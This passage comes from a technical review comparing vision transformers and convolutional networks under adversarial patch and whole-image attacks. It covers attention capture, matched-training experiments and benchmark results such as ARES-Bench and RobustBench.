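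The early results suggested that transformers and convolutional networks rely on different features. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also noticed that perturbations for ViTs followed the borders of the image patches, while those for ResNets had no clear spatial order. The success of MIG suggests a narrower difference. Each family has its own weaknesses, which plain gradient steps find first, but the two also share features that a better-designed attack can damage in both.

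## The case that patches and attention give an attacker a new target

Vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks mainly against very faint perturbations of the whole image. In most early comparisons, they were less robust against adversarial patches. The usual explanation is that an attacker who repaints an image patch controls a whole token, and self-attention can give that token far more than an equal share of influence over the other tokens.

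### How one token can dominate the average

Suppose that a query matches all 196 image tokens equally well, leaving the class token aside. Each token then receives 1/196 of the attention, or 0.5%. If an attacker raises the score of one token by s, its weight becomes

eˢ / (eˢ + 195)

A rise of 5 gives that token 43% of the attention, and a rise of 8 gives it 94%. At 94%, the attention head's output is almost a copy of that token's value, which the attacker also controls.

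A faint change to the whole image has much less effect on the weights. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, because the common factor cancels in the softmax. If no score moves by more than 0.1, no weight can grow by more than a factor of e^0.2, about 1.22. A weight of about 0.5% would then rise to 0.62% at most. This bound applies to a single layer, and small shifts can build up over 12 blocks. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) proposes attacking object detectors with a faint whole-image perturbation aimed directly at the attention weights.

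Layer normalisation rescales every token before attention, so an attacker cannot raise an attention score indefinitely by using stronger colours. The attacker can mainly choose the token's direction, and the learned query and key maps determine how high a score that direction can reach. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) measured the largest factor by which the two maps together can stretch a vector. In the first layer, it was 0.8 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-Base and 175 in a trained DeiT-Base. In the sixth layer, the trained values were lower, at about 5 and 29, but still well above the untrained value of 1.2.

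To dominate a whole layer, one key must also score highly with many different queries. Lovisotto and colleagues show when this is easy, using a simplified model in which every token has d features with mean μ and variance 1. Queries are the tokens multiplied by −w, and keys are the tokens multiplied by w, so the queries form one cluster and the keys another. If the attacker lowers every feature of one token by ε, its key moves towards the queries, and its score with a typical query rises by

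(wμ · wε · d) / √d = w²με√d

With w, μ and ε equal to 1 and d equal to 64, the rise is 8, which is enough to produce the 94% above if the scores were equal beforehand. In Lovisotto and colleagues' simulations, too, larger weights, more features and a mean further from zero made the attack easier. When the mean is zero, the queries have no common direction, so moving a key closer to some of them moves it away from others. They argue that trained transformers are usually in the vulnerable regime because their normalisation layers and bias terms give the inputs a non-zero mean.

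### Two networks with the same training

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) made the best-controlled early comparison in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which are similar in size, on ImageNet with the same recipe and no teacher network. The models reached 78.8% and 79.9% accuracy on clean images. A preliminary test shows why such matching matters. Adding two normalisation techniques to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, raised its fooling rate from 35.9% to 71.1% but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

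They then attacked DeiT-S and ResNet-50 by changing the pixels in one to four image patches. In a separate test, they applied 15 natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to randomly chosen patches at the highest severity. The table gives the fooling rates, which count natural corruptions the same way as attacks.

| Change to the image | Image patches affected | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
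| Adversarial | 1 | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| Adversarial | 3 | 77.1% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial | 4 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Natural corruption | 32 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Natural corruption | 96 | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Natural corruption | 160 | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| Natural corruption | 196 (all) | 49.8% | 38.9% |

The transformer coped better with accidental damage but worse with deliberate changes. A smaller pair, DeiT-Tiny and ResNet-18, showed the same pattern. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. They used attention rollout, which combines the attention tables of successive layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes to the output. In their examples, DeiT gave little weight to naturally corrupted image patches and more to adversarial ones. This fits the softmax account, because a naturally damaged image patch will rarely produce a key that suits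 most queries, whereas an attacker can search for a patch that does.

The adversarial fooling rates for a single image patch are averages over all 196 positions on the grid. The supplement to the conference version, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, maps the rate at each position. The rates range from 9% in one corner to 48% near the centre for ResNet-50, and from 42% to 78% for DeiT-S, which shows much less difference between the centre and the edges. ResNet-18 was still most vulnerable at the centre even on images whose main objects lay in the corners. Gu and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect more of a ResNet's internal values than corner pixels do. A test that puts the adversarial patch in a corner therefore understates the ResNet's vulnerability.

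DeiT-S was also easier to fool than ResNet-50 in several variations of the attack. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, the fooling rates were 24.9% for DeiT-S and 7.4% for ResNet-50. When the attacked region did not line up with the patch grid, DeiT-S became harder to fool but remained more vulnerable than ResNet-50. When the changes were confined to one image patch and too faint to see (about 8/255), the rates were only 4.1% and 2.9%.

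### How many pixels change, and by how much

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, made the capture of attention an explicit goal of the attack. In outline, their attack maximises

classification loss + α · (attention that all tokens give to token p, summed over heads and layers)

Here p is the token of the repainted image patch and α sets the balance between the two goals. The attack picks an image patch that draws much attention in the unaltered image. Convolutional networks have no attention weights, so there the attack picks the region to which the loss is most sensitive and uses only the classification loss.

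On 2,500 ImageNet images, repainting one image patch left DeiT-S with a robust accuracy 16.31 percentage points below that of ResNet-50. Under PGD with a limit of about a quarter of a brightness step, DeiT-S had been 18.70 points ahead, so changing only the threat model reversed the ranking of the same two networks.

The attention term contributed less to this result than the design suggests. With the classification loss alone, DeiT-S kept 6.3% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%, a gap of nearly 18 points. For DeiT-Base, adding the attention term lowered robust accuracy only from 22.1% to 19.0%. ResNet-152 kept 22.6%, so the largest networks in the comparison had similar robust accuracy.

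Fu and colleagues then restricted the attack in two ways. Sparse Patch-Fool limits the number of pixels that change, and Mild Patch-Fool limits the size of the change. The table gives some of the robust accuracies.

| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels in one image patch | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| About 25 pixels anywhere | 68.4% | 49.2% |
| About 250 pixels in one image patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
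| About 250 pixels in 16 image patches | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| About 250 pixels anywhere | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| One image patch, by up to 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One image patch, by up to 64/255 | 30.8% | 29.2% |
| One image patch, by up to 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One image patch, without limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

DeiT-S does worse than ResNet-50 only when the attacker changes most of an image patch by a large amount. When the same number of changed pixels is scattered over the image, ResNet-50 does worse. DeiT-S becomes the weaker model at a perturbation strength between 64/255 and 128/255, far above what a viewer would overlook. We would expect such a threshold from the softmax example, because a token's weight stays small until its score has risen by several units.

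Part of this pattern may come from training. Fu and colleagues used the released versions of the networks, so DeiT-S had a different training recipe from ResNet-50. With a perturbation of 8/255 in one image patch, their DeiT-S was clearly more robust than their ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues trained their networks identically and found them almost equally robust, with the ResNet slightly ahead. The attacks also differed, since Fu and colleagues chose the most influential image patch and Gu and colleagues averaged over all patches.

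The table also shows that the attack missed some perturbations. Measured robust accuracy rises from 1.4% to 3.6% when the attacker may change 250 pixels anywhere instead of only within 16 image patches. True robust accuracy cannot be higher without this restriction, because the attacker could still change only pixels in those patches.

*Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) also found that the size of the altered region mattered. The attacker could repaint several square blocks, and the experiment varied their width. Transformers matched or outperformed ResNets when the blocks were smaller than an image patch, but fell behind as the blocks approached patch size. When the attacker repainted one full image patch, accuracy fell to 13.6% for ViT, 17.3% for DeiT, 19.9% for ResNet-50 and 49.5% for ResNet-101. Joshi and colleagues emphasise the gap of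 about 30 points between ResNet-101 and the transformers, but the gap between the two ResNets is also about 30 points. With only 300 test images, the difference between DeiT and ResNet-50 is within sampling error.

They also let the attacker change 256 single pixels scattered over the image, and the transformers still did worse, with 4.7% accuracy for DeiT against 14.0% for ResNet-50. Fu and colleagues found the opposite order with almost the same number of pixels, and their attack left ResNet-50 with only 0.2%. The earlier 14.0% therefore probably reflects a weak attack more than it reflects the network, although the two groups may have used different versions of ResNet-50.

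### Is attention responsible?

An attacker who repaints an image patch gains control of a token whether or not the network uses attention. MLP-Mixer splits images into patches but has no attention, so it helps separate the effects of the two. In the test by Gu and colleagues, a single adversarial patch fooled MLP-Mixer on 31.4% of images, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50 and half as often as it fooled DeiT-S. Swin, whose attention stays within small windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. LeViT, a hybrid that begins with convolutions, fell in between. Flattening the attention weights also made DeiT harder to fool. Together these results suggest that DeiT's greater vulnerability comes from global attention rather than from the division into patches alone.

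Measurements of pixel sensitivity give weaker support. Gu and colleagues used gradients to compute how strongly the score for the correct class responded to each pixel of the attacked images. The adversarial patch covered 0.51% of the image and accounted for 0.42% of the total response in ResNet-50 and 1.98% in DeiT-S. The most sensitive pixel lay inside the patch in 0.17% of cases for ResNet-50 and 8.3% for DeiT-S. In the transformer, the patch's share of the response was thus about four times its share of the image area, but most of the response still came from other pixels. Gu and colleagues explain the mechanism by describing the attacked token as taking nearly all the attention. That seems too strong as a general description, although pixel gradients are only an indirect measure of attention weights.

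Lovisotto and colleagues suggest why ordinary attacks might not fully exploit attention. In the networks they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, because the softmax is nearly flat when one score is well above or below the rest. A gradient attack therefore works mostly through the values and barely changes the attention weights. Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term that rewards high scores for the attacked token before the softmax, where the gradient is still large. Patch-Fool's attention term comes after the softmax, so it has the small gradient that Attention-Fool is designed to avoid.

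The test used 1,000 ImageNet images with an adversarial patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner. The table shows robust accuracy for the version of the attack that targets the attention of the class token. Momentum means each step of the search also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps.

| Attack | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.5% | 36.0% | 55.1% |
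| PGD with attention term | 2.6% | 33.7% | not applicable |
| PGD with momentum | 3.1% | 16.8% | 49.0% |
| PGD with momentum and attention term | 0.1% | 13.1% | not applicable |

Momentum, which does not involve attention, weakened ViT-Base about as much as the attention term did, and weakened DeiT-Base far more. Placing the adversarial patch in the corner also favours ResNet-50. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while the accuracy of the two transformers changed little.

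Lovisotto and colleagues' clearest evidence that attention itself can fail comes from DETR, an object detector in which a ResNet extracts features and a transformer relates them to one another. They placed an adversarial patch covering less than 0.64% of the image near a corner and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and locating objects. They ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch. In the version built on ResNet-101, an ordinary attack lowered the score from 54.4 to 31.8. An attack designed only to attract attention in the first transformer layer, with no regard for the detector's output, lowered it to 2.1. When they restored the targeted token's original key, the score recovered to 50.7. The effect was much smaller in the version built on ResNet-50, where the attention-only attack left a score of 29.5. These figures come from 100 images, and Lovisotto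 and colleagues suspect that DETR's unnormalised convolutional features make its first attention layer unusually fragile.

The standard explanation is still that adversarial patches capture attention. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes them as increasing the attention given to one token and thereby steering the class token. *Corrupting Attention* limits this explanation to attention in which every token can draw on every other. *PatchGuard* (2025) argues that attention spread over many tokens is harder to attack than attention concentrated on a few, and reports lower vulnerability for brain scans on which a ViT's attention was more widely spread. Both the spread of attention and its range can matter, which may reconcile this finding with the good result for Swin, whose windows keep attention local. A window limits which tokens an attacker can reach, while the spread of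 the weights determines how much one token influences those it reaches.

### What a stronger search found

Croce and Hein argued in 2022 that earlier attacks had made both kinds of network look too robust to adversarial patches. They improved the optimisation and searched 365 positions on each image for the best place to put the adversarial patch, concentrating on the most promising. Some positions lined up with the grid of image patches, and others straddled four of them. They counted an image as robust only if the attack failed at every position. The table gives the robust accuracy on 1,000 images.

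| Training | DeiT-S | XCiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 21.4% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

With plain training, none of the three networks has any useful protection. Fu and colleagues had reported 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50, on different images. The stronger search removed nearly all of the ResNet's apparent robustness, and so nearly all of its lead over DeiT-S. XCiT-S, whose attention works across features instead of tokens, did slightly better than the other two, so a transformer is not necessarily the easier target.

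Better optimisation strengthened the attack even when the patch position was fixed. With the adversarial patch in the top left corner, Lovisotto and colleagues reduced DeiT-Base's accuracy to 13.1%. Croce and Hein reduced it to 0% with the patch in the same place and no attention term in their loss. Evidently, an attack does not need to target attention to defeat a transformer with standard training.

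These results do not refute the comparison by Gu and colleagues, who measured how often an attack succeeds at an average position, because Croce and Hein tested whether it succeeds at any position. A network that resists the attack at two out of three positions can still fail on almost every image if the attacker can choose among hundreds of positions. The difference between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 therefore matters most when the attacker cannot choose the position or has little time to search. Croce and Hein did not report results for ResNet-50 at a fixed position, so it is uncertain how much of the two-to-one difference would remain with a better optimiser.

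Adversarial training reversed the order of DeiT-S and ResNet-50, even though it used only faint whole-image perturbations. DeiT-S then led ResNet-50 by 6.9 points, about four times the standard error of that difference, but its lead over XCiT-S could be chance. DeiT-S does not lead convolutional networks in general, since a ConvNeXt that Croce and Hein trained adversarially kept 21.9% accuracy. In smaller adversarially trained networks, Fu and colleagues had found ResNet-18 ahead of DeiT-Tiny, by 23.5% to 22.5% with one repainted image patch and by 11.6% to 6.3% with two.

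Croce and Hein also saw the attention maps change with adversarial training. In the plainly trained DeiT-S, the last layer's heads mostly attended to a few scattered tokens and resembled one another. After adversarial training, they concentrated on the object, with different heads on different parts. The same attention mechanism can therefore behave quite differently depending on training.

### Differences among vision transformers

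More recent work finds large differences even between networks that share a basic design. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested four ViT-Base models that used 16-pixel image patches and differed mainly in their pre-training. They trained the upper layers of each model to decide whether an image showed a person, then optimised an adversarial patch for each with a method first developed for convolutional detectors. The method imitates creases in fabric because the adversarial patch is meant to be a pattern on clothing, but all the tests were digital.

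The models missed between 40.0% and 99.97% of people. The model pre-trained with labels on ImageNet-21k missed the fewest, and the one trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, missed the most. DINOv3, a newer model from the same line, missed 65.2%. The remaining model, which Cools and colleagues list as trained with labels on ImageNet alone, missed 66.4%. They conclude that the scale and method of pre-training strongly influence vulnerability.

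The range of 60 points is about twice the difference that Gu and colleagues found between DeiT-S and ResNet-50, but the two experiments are hardly comparable. The adversarial patches here covered 30% to 60% of the image, against 0.5% for one image patch, so they may simply have hidden the person. Cools and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, which would have shown how many errors came from covering the image, and they did not attack a convolutional classifier for comparison. The number of optimisation steps also differed between models, from about 3,000 to 5,300. These results make it risky to treat one pre-trained ViT as representative of the architecture, but they cannot show whether attention made any of the four easier to fool.

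## The case that training, not architecture, explains the difference

The transformers and convolutional networks in the early comparisons differed in training data, training recipe and often size, as well as architecture. From 2021 on, several groups argued that these other differences account for most of the gap in robustness. Their evidence is good for adversarially trained networks under whole-image perturbations, but weaker for adversarial patches and for networks without adversarial training under very faint perturbations.

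### What differed besides the architecture

The table shows typical settings for the networks that researchers compared most often.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT and DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | ImageNet, 1.3 million | ViT: often ImageNet-21k first, 14 million; DeiT: ImageNet only |
| Augmentation | Light | DeiT: RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and others |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | DeiT: AdamW |
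| Passes through the data (epochs) | About 100 | DeiT: 300 |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU |
| Normalisation | Across a batch of images | Within each token |
| Parameters | 25 million | ViT-Base: 86 million; DeiT-S: 22 million |

Extra training data changes which features a network learns, though not always for the better. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. Among normally trained networks, pre-training on ImageNet-21k made ViT more robust to AutoAttack but made Swin less robust. The pre-training task also mattered. MAE, which trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, made ViT less robust, especially to larger perturbations. ResNet-50 became more robust with MoCo v3, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image.

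Augmentation alters the training images. RandAugment applies random distortions, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and Mixup blends two images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A network that fits such blends has to change its output gradually between one image and the next, which should leave an attack fewer places where a small change to the image sharply changes the output. In adversarial training, augmentation also keeps the network from overfitting to the attack used in training. When Liu and colleagues adversarially trained the small version of Swin, RandAugment raised its robust accuracy at 4/255 from 48.7% to 49.7%, and Mixup raised it further to 54.9%. Softer target labels and averaging the weights during training brought it to 55.6%, but gains that small could be chance on 1,000 test images.

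The optimiser SGD applies one learning rate to every weight, while AdamW adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Gradients in attention layers vary widely in size, so transformers usually train poorly with SGD. Training convolutional networks and transformers with the same optimiser can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

The activation function is the simple curve that a network applies to each number between its linear maps. The two in question are

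ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They look much alike, but ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while GELU's changes smoothly. Adversarial training follows gradients twice, once to find the perturbation and once to update the weights. Where the slope jumps, the gradient is a poorer guide to what happens a short distance away, so the training attack finds weaker perturbations and the network learns less from them.

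Normalisation can matter just as much. The supplement to *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?* separates the factors behind the earlier result, in which a ResNet-18's fooling rate under an adversarial patch doubled. Standardising the weights alone raised the rate to 51.3%, and normalising groups of features alone raised it to 52.6%. BiT, a family of ResNets often used as the convolutional side in comparisons with ViT, uses both techniques. A gap between ViT and BiT may therefore come from BiT's normalisation rather than from convolution.

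Larger networks are usually more robust after adversarial training. In ARES-Bench, robust accuracy rose from 34.1% for ResNet-50 to 42.2% for ResNet-101 and 46.7% for ResNet-152. The pattern is less regular with plain training, where Shao and colleagues found their smaller ViT more robust than ViT-Base.

### A matched pair

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tried to remove these differences by training DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. To fit this schedule, they dropped three of DeiT's usual regularisation methods. DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy on clean images and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%.

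The comparison matched DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on data, size, training length and clean accuracy, but not on optimizer or augmentation. DeiT-S kept AdamW, RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, while ResNet-50 kept SGD without strong augmentation, because each model family trained badly with the other's settings.

With plain training, DeiT-S was slightly more robust than ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At the same limit, Shao and colleagues found a gap of about 27 points between ViT-Base and a ResNet-50 variant. Matching the networks thus cut the gap to about 4 points, although the two studies tested different transformers. The remaining gap is not sampling error, since Bai and colleagues tested all 50,000 validation images. They did not check whether DeiT's augmentation would have closed it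 too. At a limit of 4/255, both networks fell to zero accuracy, so the claim that they are equally robust rests mainly on the results with adversarial training.

ViT may also have some advantage under plain training. In ARES-Bench, it lost accuracy more slowly than the other plainly trained architectures as the perturbations grew. But most of these were released models trained with different recipes, a confound that Bai and colleagues set out to avoid.

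Adversarial training was hard to match between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues used a single attack step per batch and a perturbation limit of 4/255. This worked for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S reached only about 4% robust accuracy under a 5-step PGD attack, because strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the images too hard to learn from. Gradually increasing the augmentation strength over the first ten epochs raised DeiT-S's robust accuracy to about 44%.

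They then swapped parts of the training recipes. With ResNet-50's optimiser and light augmentation, DeiT-S trained stably but kept only 31.9% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, almost the same as ResNet-50's 32.3%. When they changed ResNet-50's recipe instead, AdamW made training collapse and strong augmentation made it unstable, but replacing ReLU with GELU did help.

| Network, adversarially trained | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
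|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

Switching the activation function to GELU removed a gap of 9 points. Bai and colleagues count GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network and remains after training ends. The experiment therefore does not quite show that training explains the whole gap. It is more useful for judging the effect of image patches and attention, because a network with neither matched DeiT-S to within a tenth of a point.

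The result comes from only one pair of networks, trained with a form of adversarial training that takes little compute and leaves both much less robust than the best available models. It shows that a ResNet can match a transformer at this level of robustness, but not that the two have the same maximum.

### Adversarial patches and CutMix

Bai and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, and their results seem to contradict most of the early work. Their Texture Patch Attack covers up to 10% of the image with four pieces of texture from a prepared collection. Under this attack, the plainly trained DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. They suspected that data augmentation caused the gap, since CutMix trains a network on thousands of images partly covered by unrelated content. Retraining ResNet-50 with various combinations of augmentations supported this.

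| Network and augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Texture Patch Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50, all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, and they differ by less than one point. CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by 29 points without lowering its clean accuracy. The large gap between the first row and the last came from the training images, not from the transformer. When the attack used ten pieces of texture instead of four, the best ResNet-50 kept 34.5% accuracy, 5.6 points more than DeiT-S.

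But augmentation cannot explain why Gu and colleagues found that a single repainted image patch fools DeiT-S about twice as often as ResNet-50, because they trained both networks with the same recipe. The attacks also differ: an attacker who follows the gradient can tune individual pixels until the patch's key matches most of the queries in an attention layer, while an attacker limited to a collection of textures cannot. CutMix teaches a network to tolerate foreign material in the image, but that is little evidence that the network can resist an image patch designed against it.

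### Should the training be matched at all?

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, agree that self-attention gets too much credit in the literature, but they object to Bai and colleagues' method. They argue that cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its regularisation brings it down to the level of a ResNet-50, so the comparison does little to help a practitioner choose between good models. They also consider DeiT and ResNet-50 too simple to represent their families, and would rather compare each architecture at its best.

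Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to choose a network, but training each network in its own best way reintroduces confounders when the aim is to find out what causes a difference. Bai and colleagues trained for the full 300 epochs for their tests on unusual natural images and reached the same conclusions, but they did not repeat the adversarial attacks on networks trained that long.

Pinto and colleagues tested 13 models, nearly all as released: six BiT networks, three ConvNeXts, two ViTs and two Swins. All were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The tests measured how well the models performed when the kind of image shifted, how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and whether they relied on misleading cues. They did not include adversarial attacks, but they are relevant here because many accounts of adversarial robustness rest on the assumption that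 attention leads a network to better features.

One test joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Each model was fine-tuned on these pairs and then tested with one half randomised. Every model kept at least 95.7% accuracy when the photographs were randomised, but fell to between 48% and 53%, about the level of guessing, when the digits were. The transformers had learned the digit, which was the easier cue, and ignored the photograph, as the convolutional networks had, even though attention gave them access to the whole image.

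Neither architecture was consistently better on other cues. When Pinto and colleagues replaced an object's background with one from another class rather than its own, the ConvNeXts lost 2.9 to 3.6 points and the transformers lost 4.0 to 4.5. On images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, the larger ViT scored highest, at 47.2%, and the smaller Swin scored lowest, at 27.0%, with every convolutional network in between.

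The next table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and on three collections of unusual ones: ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies), ImageNet-R (artistic renderings) and ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches).

| | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L | ViT-L | BiT, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 196 million | 195 million | 304 million | 936 million |
| ImageNet | 86.3% | 85.8% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
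| ImageNet-A | 58.2% | 59.5% | 47.1% | 30.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 64.6% | 64.2% | 61.5% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 35.1% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are nearly tied throughout, while BiT, the other convolutional network, does much worse than ConvNeXt-L despite having almost five times as many parameters. This supports another of Pinto's objections, that equal parameter counts do not make two networks comparable. For example, ViT-L has almost the same number of parameters with 16-pixel image patches as with 32-pixel ones, but it needs about four times as much computation with the smaller patches.

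Even the preparation of the test images can distort a comparison. For the BiT figures above, Pinto and colleagues resized and cropped the images in the same way as for all the other models. Preparing the images as the model library recommends for BiT raised the same network's score on ImageNet-A from 30.8% to 58.5%, level with ConvNeXt-L.

Bai and colleagues also concluded that transformers really are better on unusual natural images. On ImageNet-A, their DeiT-S scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. The best training recipe they found raised ResNet-50 to 6.3%, and training it to imitate DeiT-S gave only 5.2%. They attributed the remaining gap to attention-like architecture. ImageNet-A is a poor test of that because its photographs were selected for fooling a ResNet-50, although DeiT-S also led on two other image collections. ConvNeXt matches Swin without attention, and *Can CNNs Be More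 Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that convolutional networks with a modified design outperform transformers on unusual images. The weakness Bai and colleagues found therefore seems specific to ResNet rather than common to convolutional networks.

### The strongest adversarially trained networks

If architecture matters, its effect might be clearer among networks trained as well as possible. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four strong networks from ARES-Bench with human judgements. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, ResNet-101 kept 42.2% accuracy, ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel image patches) 49.7%, ConvNeXt-L 60.1% and Swin-L 62.3%. A transformer ranks first and a ResNet last, which at first sight favours transformers.

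The four networks are too different to show that architecture explains the difference. ResNet-101 has 44.5 million parameters, ViT-B/16 has 86.6 million, Swin-L has 196.5 million and ConvNeXt-L has 197.8 million. According to Reznik and colleagues, ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule with SGD, while the other three had 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. The two convolutional networks differ by 17.9 points, more than the two transformers (12.6) and far more than Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L (2.2).

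ARES-Bench contains enough other networks to compare ones of similar size. All the networks in the next table were adversarially trained at 4/255 with three attack steps per batch.

| Parameters, roughly | ResNet | ViT | ConvNeXt | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 million | 34.1% | 43.7% | | |
| 50 to 60 million | 46.7% | | 54.3% | 55.6% |
| 85 million | | 49.7% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| Just under 200 million | | | 60.1% | 62.3% |

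ResNets trail at every size where they appear. Swin consistently leads ConvNeXt by 0.5 to 2.2 points, but these gaps are within sampling error on 1,000 images. ViT, the only one of the four with attention across the whole image, is 7 points behind a ConvNeXt of the same size. Global attention therefore gives no visible advantage here over a good convolutional network.

Part of the ResNets' deficit seems to come from the training recipe. Without augmentation and the other additions, the small Swin scored 48.7%, only 2 points more than the similarly sized ResNet-152, but its lead grew to 9 points with them. Liu and colleagues left ResNets out of this experiment because they considered some of the additions unsuitable for older networks, so how much the additions would have helped a ResNet-152 is unknown.

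Liu and colleagues attribute Swin's success to its hierarchical design combined with self-attention. They also write that patch-like input, larger kernels and fewer activation and normalisation layers matter most, and ConvNeXt has all of these without attention. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and because Liu and colleagues did not vary the features one at a time, their results do not show which is correct.

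RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, gives a more precise measurement because it uses 5,000 ImageNet images. Its founding paper, *RobustBench* (2020), chose AutoAttack because researchers' own evaluations tend to overstate robustness. As of May 2026, versions of Swin-L hold the first three places in its ImageNet list for 4/255, with robust accuracies of 59.7%, 59.6% and 58.9%. A combination of Swin-L with a newer ConvNeXt is fourth and ConvNeXt-L is fifth, both with 58.5%. The best ViT, a ViT-Base with a convolutional stem, is twelfth with 54.7%. The list has no larger ViT, so it doesn't show how well global attention would perform at the size of the leading models.

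Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Results for the same architecture vary much more between training methods. Four entries use Swin-B, the middle-sized version, with robust accuracies of 56.2%, 55.9%, 51.6% and 38.3%. Three ResNet-50s range from 26.2% to 35.0%. The best of them practically equals the ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues improved with GELU, so a better training procedure may help about as much as the smoother activation function.

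*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why attention might matter so little after adversarial training. It analyses a very simple transformer with one attention layer and a fixed linear output. One token in each image carries a signal vector μ that depends on the class, and the others carry random noise of standard deviation σ. The attacker may move every token by up to τ. If τ is small compared with ‖μ‖, the length of μ, attention learns to pick out the signal much as it would in plain training. If τ is larger, though still of the order of ‖μ‖ at most, the perturbations cancel the updates to the attention weights, so the weights stay almost equal and the network acts as a linear classifier.

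It can be robust all the same. With suitable data and enough training, the error under attack is, in both cases, at most

exp(−C · (‖μ‖ − τ)² / σ²)

for some constant C. The attacker in effect subtracts τ from the strength of the signal, whether or not attention has learned anything. Attention still helps the network to learn faster and from weaker signals.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to full-sized networks. In the adversarially trained DeiT-S that Croce and Hein examined, attention concentrated on the object and differed between heads, so it was far from uniform. The theory shows that a transformer can become robust without using its attention, but real transformers evidently use theirs.

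### More data and larger networks

Pre-training plays a smaller part in adversarial training than the early comparisons might suggest. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained Swin-B from different starting weights. It reached 57.3% robust accuracy from random weights and 57.4% from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has ten times as many images as ImageNet-1k. This pre-training made the network learn faster but not end up more robust. Starting from weights pre-trained with SimMIM, a method similar to MAE, led to 55.9%. For ViT-Base, starting from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, lowered robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

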